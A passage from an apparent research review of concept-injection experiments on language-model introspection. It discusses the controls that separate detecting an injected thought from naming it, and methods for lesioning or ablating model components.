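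None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. Sridharan concludes that injection first unsettles the choice between yes and no and then, because the vector is still active, supplies the concept word. This account almost exactly describes a model that recognises nothing. However, we would expect the same result from a model that detects injections without identifying them, since it would say yes whatever the concept. The mismatch test measures identification, so failing it is not evidence against detection. The test may also be insensitive, because averaging over all 35 combinations of depth and strength tested could hide the difference if a model can identify concepts at only one of them.

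### Oddity from any source

Even a model with a real internal signal may be detecting that something is odd, rather than that its activations have been altered. In Lindsey's design the two always occur together, because only the injection trials are odd. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Nothing is added to the model's activations in these trials, so a model that can recognise an injection should not report one.

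Singh and colleagues first gave the models only two possible answers, an injected thought or nothing unusual. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished injections from ordinary trials about as well as Lindsey's models had, with very few false alarms, but both also frequently reported injections on gaslight trials. The models may have done this because they had no better answer available, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing unusual". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

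These models may still be able to detect injections. Singh and colleagues say that training could probably teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart, and that a system could monitor its own states accurately without knowing what caused them. The gaslight prompt is also a peculiar control, since a model told to obsess over bread may really have an unusual amount of bread-related activity. If so, "Yes, there is a thought about bread" would be a fair description of its state, even though it would be wrong about the cause.

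A yes on a gaslight trial is a false positive under the definition of an anomaly used here, because the input text fully accounts for the model's state. A lesion study can treat these trials as a second kind of control and report their false positive rate separately. It can also inject random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. If a lesion lowers the rate of yes answers for injected concepts, gaslight prompts and random vectors alike, it has probably damaged a general sensitivity to oddity, which the researcher should not call a detector of internal tampering.

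Singh and colleagues warn that accurate reports alone can't show how a model arrives at them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the residual stream became unusually large would detect many injections while monitoring only the stream's size. It would miss tampering that left that size unchanged.

### What the controls leave unexplained

In a review published on 4 December 2026 for Eleos AI, a research group concerned with the possible welfare of AI systems, Shiller tests how much explanations of this kind can account for without introspection. The review's replications also examine how the models' accounts of themselves affect their answers, since a model that denies having any mental states will deny injected ones too. Shiller concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for introspection. This conclusion rests partly on a judgement about the burden of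 proof, which is that nobody should assume present training methods are likely to produce introspection. Shiller adds that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, and that it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

The main reply is that a general disturbance does not easily explain some results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts only into the earlier context. A document about introspection raised detection to 39.9%, and it also raised the information the model conveyed about which of nine concepts they had injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would be 3.17 bits. If the concepts were equally common and errors fell evenly on the other eight, the rise would be from about 48% correct to about 61%, compared with 11% for guessing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue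 that this rules out generic noise, which seems right because noise that affected all concepts alike could not reveal which one had been injected.

The small rise in false positives is weaker evidence, since a bias that appears only under injection would not show up in trials without one. Information about the concept also need not come from recognition. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection's effects may persist in the model's stored record of earlier tokens without the model recognising them. Asking the model to name any word, after the same injection and the same document, would test that objection.

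Both sides could be right about different models. The yes/no answers of Llama 3.1 8B are useless as a detection score, while the Qwen model in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment still shows some effect after the obvious controls. The safest approach is therefore to run the controls on the same model that will be lesioned, and to repeat them after each lesion. Suppose an injection raises Δ by 5 on the detection question and by 3 on a matched control question, a difference of 2. If a lesion lowers these increases to 3 and 1, the difference is still 2, so the lesion has reduced only the effect common to both questions, however far the detection rate has fallen. If the increases are both 3 after the lesion, it has removed the part specific to detection.

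| Confound | Control | Effect on the detection score | Effect on the identification score | False dissociation it can create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General push towards yes, or loss of confidence | Control questions with the same starting Δ, or a choice between sentences | Raises it | None on forced identification, but raises the joint rate | A lesion that removes the push seems to impair only detection. |
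| Push towards yes that depends on the prompt's wording | False claims in the same format and of the same length | Raises it | None on forced identification, but raises the joint rate | A lesion that removes the push seems to impair only detection. |
| Steering leakage | Stop injecting before the answer, subtract the rate at which the concept appears when the model may name any word, and test mismatched concepts | Little or none | Raises it | Naming seems to survive the loss of recognition, or a lesion that blocks leakage seems to impair only identification. |
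| Sensitivity to any oddity | Text-only manipulation and random vectors | Raises it if the score is meant to measure internal anomalies | Little or none | A loss of general sensitivity looks like the loss of a specific detector. |
| Different prompts for the two tasks | Prompts with the same length and layout | Raises or lowers it | Raises or lowers it | A lesion that affects the handling of one prompt seems to impair only that task. |

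## Separating the two without lesions

Researchers can try to separate detection from identification without damaging a model, by changing the prompt, the injection or the training and checking whether only one score changes. Lederman and Mahowald made the most thorough attempt, in four experiments on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning a model can notice an injection without knowing what it represents. This describes the models' answers well, but it is much less clear that identification depends on a different mechanism, because their manipulations mostly change identification and have little effect on detection.

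### Detection without the right name

The 821 concepts in the first experiment included the 50 on Lindsey's list. Qwen's peak rates were 53.9% for detection and 13.9% for correct naming, and Llama's were 31.7% and 12.9%. Strict grading doesn't explain the gap, since Lederman and Mahowald told the grader to accept close associates, such as "cold" for "snow". The choice of strengths may have favoured detection slightly in Llama, because they kept only strengths at which the best layer detected at least 25% of injections and set no such minimum for naming.

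A small replication by the blogger bamdad, in *Same size, different mind*, found a more extreme gap between detection and identification. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reported an injected thought on 47% of 216 injection trials and never reported one when there was no injection, but it never named the concept. This is weak evidence because it comes from six concepts and one injection strength.

Gaps like these may mean only that naming is harder than detection. Qwen's results by layer are more informative. Detection peaked with the injection at layer 30 and naming peaked with it at layer 70, so moving the injection from layer 30 to layer 70 lowered detection and raised naming. This crossed pattern is hard to explain if both tasks rely on a single resource. However, the injection continued while Qwen wrote its answer, so it could have steered Qwen directly toward the right name, which would explain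 why naming peaked at such a late layer. Llama's scores did not show this crossed pattern.

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong names, and more than 85% at layers 20 to 35 with the stronger injections. Even without an injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 96.9% when Lederman and Mahowald asked it to name a word. On most trials where it detected an injection but misnamed it, Qwen therefore seems to have given a default word. Llama's wrong names are harder to explain, because "apple" was still the most common, at 21.3%, even though Llama gave it a probability of only 0.01% in response to the same request.

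The wrong names count against one rival explanation of detection. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman suggest that injecting "bread" may steer a model towards talking about bread, and that "yes" is simply a convenient way to begin. In their pilot tests on an untrained model, detection fell when they asked only for a one-word yes or no. But if this steering were the whole explanation, a model that said yes should go on to talk about bread, and Qwen usually talked about apples instead.

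### Three ways of changing the naming score

The second experiment primed the model by replacing the scripted "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Blood." Priming raised correct naming more than it raised detection. A single source of evidence for both naming and detection could easily produce this result. A listener who has just read the word "blood" will more easily make out that word across a noisy room, but will be only slightly better at telling that somebody is speaking. The prime also puts the right answer in the transcript, where the model can copy it without recognising anything. A mismatched prime would help to measure this copying. If the experimenter injects "blood" and primes "violin", a model that copies will answer "violin".

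In their third experiment, Lederman and Mahowald controlled for leakage by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Mentions of the concept fell clearly for injections at layers 50 to 90. Detection didn't change significantly at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75, and changed only slightly at other layers. The researchers infer that the model doesn't settle on a name when it detects the injection, and that continuing the injection helps it produce the name later.

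Separate significance tests can't show that the two scores responded differently. Suppose a manipulation raises naming from 10% to 15% and detection from 50% to 55%, with 400 trials in each condition. The first change is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.16), although both are five points. The right test compares the two changes directly. Qwen's results would probably pass such a test at the later layers because mentions fell so much, but the choice of scale becomes a problem there.

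At layer 80, Qwen detected only 2.4% of injections under continuous steering, so detection could fall by at most 2.4 points. If stopping early lowered both scores by half a standard deviation on the bell curve, a mention rate of 50% would drop 19 points, to 31%, while a detection rate of 2.4% would drop less than two points, to 0.7%. Detection actually rose slightly, to 3.6%, which doesn't fit a shared loss. But a change that small at such a low rate is poor evidence that detection is robust.

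At layers 20 to 40, around the peak of detection, stopping early made no significant difference to mentions. The separation therefore appears mainly at layers beyond Qwen's detection peak, where leakage is strongest. Mentions are also a looser measure than identifications, because they include answers that use the concept word while denying any injection.

The fourth experiment measured when names appear in Qwen's answers. Wrong names came about 12 words in, where "apple" falls in "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The injected thought is about apple." Correct names came later, at about word 15 for injections at layer 20 and word 43 for those at layer 35. When a grader read 2,915 answers piece by piece, the decision about detection became clear first, often at the first token, followed by wrong names and then correct ones.

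Detection comes first partly because the question asks about it first. The delay in correct names is more informative, because a model that had identified the concept from the start should name it as promptly as it says "apple". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen guesses "apple" by default unless the steering is strong enough to change its answer. However, the timing data come from layers 20 to 35, where stopping the injection early had no significant effect on mentions. At those layers, Qwen may instead be slowly working out the name from a trace in the prompt. Repeating the timing test with the injection stopped early would help decide between these explanations.

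Timing also can't show that detection and identification change independently of each other. If evidence about the concept builds up gradually, a model may have enough to report an anomaly long before it has enough to choose the right noun from thousands.

### People who give the wrong reason

Lederman and Mahowald compare these wrong names to findings by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in a 1977 review that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People could say what they had decided, but their explanations often missed what had influenced them. Qwen's "apple" resembles such an explanation because it is fluent, easy to produce and unrelated to the cause.

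The parallel covers only half of the result. Nisbett and Wilson studied whether people know the causes of their judgements, whereas the identification question is about the content of an injected thought. People can be wrong about why they chose something and still know what they are thinking about. They can also give a wrong reason without noticing any outside influence. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose between two photographs of faces and then received the one they had not chosen. Many didn't notice, and some explained a choice they had never made. These people failed to detect the swap, whereas Qwen often detected the injection. A closer human parallel would be people who correctly sense that something has influenced them but name the wrong influence.

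### The missing reverse case

Priming and stopping early both affect naming more than detection. A manipulation with the reverse effect would make the model more sensitive to injections, not just more likely to answer yes, while leaving its forced identification unchanged. Naming accuracy must have room to change, and the experiment must be large enough to show that it hasn't changed. With 200 trials per condition and naming accuracy at 20%, the difference in accuracy between conditions is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Narrowing that to two points takes about 3,100 trials per condition.

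Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came close to a reverse case in Gemma 3 27B. They made a steering vector from the difference in the model's activity between injection trials where it leaned towards yes and those where it leaned towards no. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, adding this vector at layer 45 raised yes answers to 39% but left the joint score at 2.7%. It looks as if detection improved while naming stayed the same.

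Neither half of that description is accurate. With the standard prompt, the same vector produced false alarms on 83% of trials without an injection, so it can make the model say yes whether or not there is anything to detect. The 2.7% joint score also undercounts naming, because on 49% of trials the model named the injected concept as something it saw in the image, which the score counts as a failure. With a third prompt, which asked about the injection before the image, the vector raised detection from zero to 80% and naming from zero to 38.7%, so the name was evidently available to the model even when it didn't report it.

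Another contrast from the same experiments looks even more like a double dissociation, but it doesn't compare detection and naming on the same disturbance. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added a random vector at the positions that represent the image, Gemma reported an injection on 46% of trials. When they added a vector for a visual concept at the same layer, Gemma named the concept as visible on 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. The random vector was four times as strong and had no concept for Gemma to name. The two results therefore show only that different disturbances lead to different reports.

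### When the injection is only in earlier text

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the main evidence that detection and identification go together. To test identification, they waited until the injection had stopped, then gave their Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for a number, so leakage of the word "bread" doesn't directly help the model choose the right digit. The document about introspection that improved detection also raised the information about the injected concept from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

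Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took these figures from the model's activity at layer 62 of 64, not from its final answers, and the information declined in the last layers. It also varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model gave the right concept a probability of 99.7% when it was "programming" and 95.6% when it was "truth", but only 0.2% when it was "bread". The average over the nine concepts was about 30%, against 11% for guessing. "Programming" was also a common wrong answer, with an average probability of 43% across all nine injections, so it was something like a default guess for this model, similar to "apple".

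Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, combining four ways of describing the injection with six choices of background document. They found that prompts that improved detection tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68, and they take this as a sign of a common capacity. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. These results aren't evidence that detection and identification are independent, because even if the 24 prompts counted as independent observations, a correlation of 0.23 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

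A common capacity for detection and identification doesn't easily explain the pattern of results across three of the prompts given to the smaller Qwen model. Detection accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.

| Description of the injection | Background document | Information about the concept | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | None | 0.61 bits | 50% |
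| Literal | AI introspection | 1.05 bits | 70% |
| Poetic | Human introspection | 1.66 bits | About 50% |

Both scores rise between the first two rows and move in opposite directions between the last two. This is a reversed association, and in one case information about the concept is at its highest while detection is at chance. But the detection score depends on the model's threshold for saying yes. If the poetic wording makes it say yes, or no, on nearly every trial, its accuracy will be close to 50% however good its evidence is. The two measures also come from different depths in the model. Calculating sensitivity from the logits at layer 62 for all 24 prompts would show whether the reversal is real.

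Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the injection can persist without the model recognising it, and this applies to all these identification scores. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this, and add that a general anomaly signal and a persisting trace could together produce both of their results. Lederman and Mahowald defend content-agnostic detection by accepting that information about content reaches the answer by another route, and a separation requires two routes. One way to test their reply would be to show the model the same list and ask which concept the earlier text was most about. If the model did equally well, the identification score wouldn't depend on treating the concept as injected.

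Their control with random vectors is harder to reconcile with the idea that detection ignores content altogether. Concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points across 16 prompts, but random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.24 points. Detection in this model therefore depends on the kind of vector, even if it doesn't require identifying the concept.

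### Training one capacity or both

Training could provide the reverse case, because a researcher can reward a model for detecting injections and never for naming them. The first large study, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), rewarded both together, since every positive answer in its main training set included the concept's name, as in "Anomaly detected: {concept}". It trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named 71.2%, with no false positives. Detection ranged from 43% to 95.5% across the seven models, but each named between two thirds and six sevenths of the concepts it detected, which is unsurprising given that they were trained to do both at once.

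Two kinds of misleading text affected a trained Gemma 2 model differently. When the experimenter injected one concept but claimed to be injecting another, the model named the wrong concept on 11% of trials. When background text discussed the other concept, the model answered correctly on only 70% of trials but never named a wrong concept, so it presumably denied the injection on the rest. So the false claim seems to interfere with naming the concept, and the background text with detecting the injection. Requiring the model to name a concept on the trials where it denied an injection would show whether it could still identify the right one.

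Thompson and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma 3 27B, one to answer whether a concept had been injected and the other to answer that and also name the concept. They injected concepts at layer 42 and only into the prompt, which limits leakage. They tested both versions and the original model on new concepts.

| Model | Injections detected | False positives | Injected concepts named |
|---|---|---|---|
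| Untrained | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Trained on detection | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Trained on both | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

This appears to be the missing case, since detection became perfect and naming barely changed. The third row makes that more convincing because it shows that injections of this strength carry enough information to name most of the concepts. The model trained on detection had the same information but didn't use it to name them.

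However, its detection didn't transfer well either. When Thompson and colleagues asked this version to name the concept or say that there was none, it correctly said that there was none on only 50.6% of trials without an injection, although it had never raised a false alarm on the detection questions. So the training seems to have taught it to answer one family of questions, and it may have failed to name concepts partly because it couldn't handle a different kind of question. The test is also incomplete, because nobody trained a version on naming alone and then measured its detection.

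The model learned to name concepts but could do little else with them. Thompson and colleagues injected six concepts and asked whether each was living or nonliving. The version trained on both tasks answered "living" for concrete, symbols and spears. When they asked for the opposite of "champions", it answered "champions". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the training mainly linked each vector to its word, which is narrower than identification usually implies.

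A third study tested whether training models to name an injected concept helps them notice the injection. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection, with or without naming the concept in the answer. Adding the name lowered accuracy at finding the sentence in all three models, from 60.6% to 55.5% in the smallest, from 34.7% to 20.2% in the next and from 28.3% to 21.4% in the largest. If noticing and naming depended on one capacity, we might expect practice at naming to help. But the longer answer gives the model more to learn from each example, so less of the training may go into finding the sentence.

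These results are weak evidence about models without such training. A model rewarded only for saying yes or no will learn whatever distinguishes injections from controls, but it isn't trained to name what was injected, so the separation results from the researcher's choice of reward. Training could separate the answers to almost any two questions about the same activity in this way, including two that an untrained model would answer using a single signal. Singh and colleagues excluded specially trained models from their tests because training may give a model a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity.

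Rivera and Africa found direct evidence of such a change in Gemma 2. In the trained model, the effects of different concept vectors gradually turn through the later layers towards one shared direction that makes "yes" more likely. A signal that is nearly the same for every concept carries little information about which concept produced it, so the trained model has something like content-agnostic detection. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a similar way but towards a different direction. When Rivera and Africa added that version of the signal to the trained model, it didn't trigger detection. They conclude that training redirected an existing process towards a new output.

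The trained detector also responds to different things than an untrained model does. It was trained to ignore random vectors, and it correctly rejected 94% of them in testing. Separating that detector from naming would therefore tell us about a learned response to a certain family of concept vectors. An untrained model may be reacting to any unusual disturbance, so testing whether its noticing and naming are separable requires intervening on that model without training it first.

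## Making a lesion in a language model

A researcher lesions a language model by overwriting part of its activity while it runs, so the model is intact on the next run. The researcher has to choose which part to overwrite and what to replace it with, and a poor choice of either can make general damage look like the loss of one capacity.

### What to remove

The largest common targets are the whole attention output or MLP output of one layer. Attention consists of several heads, each of which gathers different information from earlier tokens and adds its own output to the residual stream. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. A researcher can also ablate a single head or neuron. Smaller targets allow more specific conclusions, but the model is more likely to work normally without them.

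A researcher can also remove a direction from the residual stream, whichever components wrote it:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here d is a direction of length 1, and h · d measures how far the stream points along it. Removing the refusal-related direction from Gemma was a lesion of this kind.

Features are another target. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few items from a long list of features. Each feature is a direction that ideally has one recognisable meaning. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the result for a layer's output c as

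c = e + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ

where each v is a feature, each β is its activity, and k is usually below 500. The error e is whatever the features fail to capture. A transcoder also uses a long list of features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe what the MLP does, whereas an autoencoder's features describe what a set of activations contains.

To change one transcoder feature, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds this vector to the MLP's output:

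Δ = (T − F)d

F is the feature's current activity, T is the activity the researcher wants, and d is the direction in which the feature writes. If a feature has an activity of 3 with an injection and 8 without one, adding 5d undoes the injection's effect on that feature. The edit leaves everything the transcoder missed unchanged, which limits accidental damage. But a feature lesion with no effect is weak evidence, because the capacity may depend on what the transcoder missed.

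The choice of token positions can create a false dissociation. A model usually reports detection before it names the concept. If a component is disabled only at the last token of the prompt, it is working again by the time the model writes the name, so the lesion could impair detection and spare naming even if both depend on that component. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled attention heads both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the answer, which avoids this problem.

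The experimenter adds the injected vector directly to the residual stream, so ablating components can't remove it. A lesion study therefore still needs the controls for steering leakage.

### What to put in its place

In the table, a is the output of the chosen component, x is the current input and x′ is another input.

| Replacement | New value of a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the model need anything from this component? |
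| Mean | The average of a(x′) over many inputs | Does the model need what the component computed for this particular input? |
| Resampled | a(x′), with x′ chosen at random | What happens if the component responds to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(x′), with x′ differing from x in one relevant way | Does that difference affect the answer through this component? |
| Uninjected run | a(x), recorded without the injection | Does the injection affect the answer through this component? |

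*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible. It also calculates each mean from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, because a component's normal output depends on the position.

In a concept injection experiment, the result can depend on which inputs are used to compute the mean. Replacing a component's activation with its mean over trials with many different injected concepts removes what is specific to one concept, such as "bread", but keeps whatever all the injections have in common. If detection relies on that common part, the lesion will impair naming and spare detection even when one component carries both signals. Using the mean over trials without an injection removes both the concept-specific part and the common part.

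The most direct choice is to replace the component's output with its value from the uninjected run, because the prompt is the same and only the injection's effect disappears. But on a control trial nothing is injected, so the replacement is identical to the original output and the false positive rate can't change. An unchanged false positive rate therefore isn't evidence that the lesion is harmless.

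A researcher can also inject one concept, such as "bread", and replace the component's output with the output it produced when "violin" was injected. There is still an anomaly to detect, but the component now carries the wrong content. If the component helps only with naming, this swap should make the model less likely to say "bread", and perhaps more likely to say "violin", without affecting detection.

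Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a single scale. They take a component's activity on an input and on a matched input with the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between the two activities and Δ is the matched input's activity minus the current one, then replacing the activity with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps their values.

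The same arithmetic shows how zero ablation can go wrong in a concept injection experiment. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 without an injection and 2 with one. On an injection trial, m is 4 and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2 and strengthens the signal the lesion was supposed to remove. On a control trial, Δ is −4 and the dose is −2, so the neuron's activity now looks like the result of a stronger injection than the real one. A researcher might see more reports of injected thoughts and conclude that the neuron suppresses detection, when setting it to zero had only changed its activity in the same way as an injection.

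Ahmad and colleagues find that mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair of inputs. Because the formula divides by Δ, inputs that differ only slightly can receive very large doses. Researchers who use zero, mean or resampled values therefore do not control the dose, which differs on every trial.

### Patching tests sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher records its output during an injection trial and patches that output into a run of the same prompt without an injection. If the model now claims to detect an injected thought, the component's output is enough to produce the claim. Repeating the patch with forced identification tests whether the output is enough for the model to name the thought. A patch may just make the model more likely to answer yes, so this test also needs the control questions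 for yes-bias.

A small example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two tests can give different results. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that carries the word "Nobel" forward and a neuron that activates only when it receives both words. Ablating either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. But when the input words have been changed, patching the neuron alone restores the answer, while patching the head alone doesn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

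If two components are redundant, patching either one produces the answer, but ablating only one has no effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a component found by patching as *the* mechanism, although others may be just as sufficient. If a component in a lesion study is sufficient for detection but apparently unnecessary, another component can probably do the same job, so the researcher should ablate the likely candidates together.

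### Damage beyond the target

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component may push relevant ones outside their normal range. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it replaces the component's output with its average output.

A lesion is itself an anomaly, so a lesioned model may be right when it reports something odd on a control trial. If false positives rise after a lesion, researchers should check whether unrelated lesions of the same size also raise them before concluding that the model has become worse at telling injections from controls.

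Graded doses help to reveal general damage. Instead of replacing a component's output a with a value r all at once, the researcher can use

a′ = a + k(r − a)

and raise k from 0 to 1. If naming falls steadily while detection stays level, the lesion is probably selective. If both hold up for a while and then collapse together, it has probably damaged something they share.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) used lesions of increasing size to imitate Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. These targeted lesions did much more harm than random lesions of equal size. In OLMo, a standard transformer, performance soon fell to a similar low level after either targeted lesion. The disorders were easier to tell apart in OLMoE, which divides its work among specialised subnetworks. So two lesions can each do more harm than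 a random lesion without producing different deficits.

A random lesion needs to match the targeted one in size and depth, and preferably in other ways. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) compared each set of attention heads with 30 random sets of the same size and found that an apparent 4.8- to 6.4-fold difference between the effects of ablating different sets came from their sizes. Matching the number of components may not be enough either, because replacing the output of a nearly inactive neuron changes almost nothing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, matched the length and position of the change that ablation makes. One of its controls also kept the size of each number in that change and altered only the signs.

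Comparing the targeted lesion with 30 random lesions gives a rough significance test. If the targeted lesion were no different from the random ones, it would have about a 1 in 31 chance, or 3%, of being the most selective. Testing at the 1% level requires 99 random lesions.

These comparisons matter because some models are fragile. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads that seemed to have particular roles in reasoning. In Qwen3, this lowered accuracy far more than ablating other heads at random. In Mistral, both kinds of lesion sharply lowered accuracy, so the targeted result alone would have been misleading.

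Lesions of equal size can differ in how much they disrupt the model's writing. The usual measure of this disruption is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A researcher can strengthen the random lesions until they raise perplexity as much as the targeted lesion does, then compare how the two kinds of lesion affect detection and naming. If the random lesions harm naming just as much, the targeted lesion may have harmed it only by making the model less fluent.

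A model can remain fluent after a lesion but lose other abilities, so researchers also use general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, ablating the heads for a single part of the reasoning process barely affected MMLU scores in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. It had a larger effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, so the same kind of lesion was less selective in those models.

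### When later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model can partly compensate for damage to one of its layers. They asked a model with 7 billion parameters to complete facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, after they ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the model's original answer than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

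*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures such compensation by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding any effect through later components.

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

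Part of self-repair happens without any other head or MLP responding. A model rescales the residual stream before turning it into logits. Removing a head tends to reduce the stream's norm, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining support for the answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains perhaps 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that what looks like repair is opposition that was there before the lesion. In the example above, later components would normally respond to the head's 0.5 by subtracting 0.3. Ablating the head removes the 0.5 and also the reason for the 0.3, so the net loss is 0.2. They call such components counterweights and describe a component's contribution to the answer as

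E = b + γλ

where λ is the dose given to the ablated component, b is the part that doesn't depend on it, and γ is the strength of the connection. Counterweights have a negative γ. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 downstream neurons and directions had a reliable γ, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to three doses also predicted the effects of doses in between.

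This is good evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage, at least in that task. But Ahmad and colleagues studied a single answer token and selected components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Their formula may not hold for a model that writes several sentences about an injected thought.

Patrawala and colleagues found similar opposition in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Such corrections can hide a deficit without violating subtractivity.

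A lesion that damages both detection and naming could produce a false dissociation if later layers compensate more for one than the other. Suppose a component is equally important for both, but later layers make up for most of the loss in detection and none of the loss in naming. The lesion will then seem to impair only naming. A random lesion of the same size won't reveal the problem, because *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found that compensation depends on what the ablated block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

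The remedy is to freeze the suspected compensators by holding their outputs at their pre-lesion values. If detection survives the lesion but fails when layer 50 is also frozen, layer 50 was compensating. Freezing every later component would make the lesion appear less harmful than it is, because some of those components normally pass on the ablated component's signal, and their frozen outputs would still contain it.

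### Components with several functions

Even a clean lesion of a whole component may remove several functions at once. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose loss imitates Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Excluding heads its method could not rank, it found that the lesions for the two disorders shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. In one pair, the Wernicke lesion was a single head, which was also one of the 578 heads in the Broca lesion.

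A component can also help one task and hinder another, as *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) found for individual neurons. If a component helps a model name injected concepts but suppresses its reports of them, ablating it will lower naming accuracy and raise the detection rate. This result doesn't show that detection works without the component's other functions, even though it looks like a particularly strong dissociation. Ablating smaller parts of the component, such as single directions or features, can show whether the two effects can be separated.

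Ablating one feature may not remove a whole concept. An autoencoder with a short list of features may have one for bread, while an autoencoder with a longer list may have separate features for loaves, toast and baking. Ablating one of these leaves the others active. The researcher can therefore ablate related features in growing groups and compare the effect with that of ablating the whole MLP. If ablating the whole MLP has a far larger effect than ablating all the chosen features together, the features have probably missed something important. Patrawala and colleagues add that a feature found after one layer may not last, because the next layer may remove it. They think this gives transcoders an advantage over autoencoders, especially transcoders whose features span several layers.

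Searching for a site among many also produces false findings. If a model names half of the injected concepts and a researcher tests 100 harmless lesions on 50 trials each, chance alone will make the worst lesion appear to lower naming by about 18 percentage points. This is another reason to test the chosen site on new concepts. The new concepts should be of several kinds, because otherwise a site that matters only for naming foods could pass as a site for naming in general.

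### A published double dissociation

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) claim a double dissociation between language and reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models were about equally accurate in all four areas (81–85%), which makes it less likely that a lesion affects one area more only because its tasks are harder.

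Han and colleagues paired each problem with a version containing a small change that reversed or altered the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" with "130 − 129 =". They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by the effect a small change in its activity would have on the answer. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with its value on the partner problem, and tested the model on a different task.

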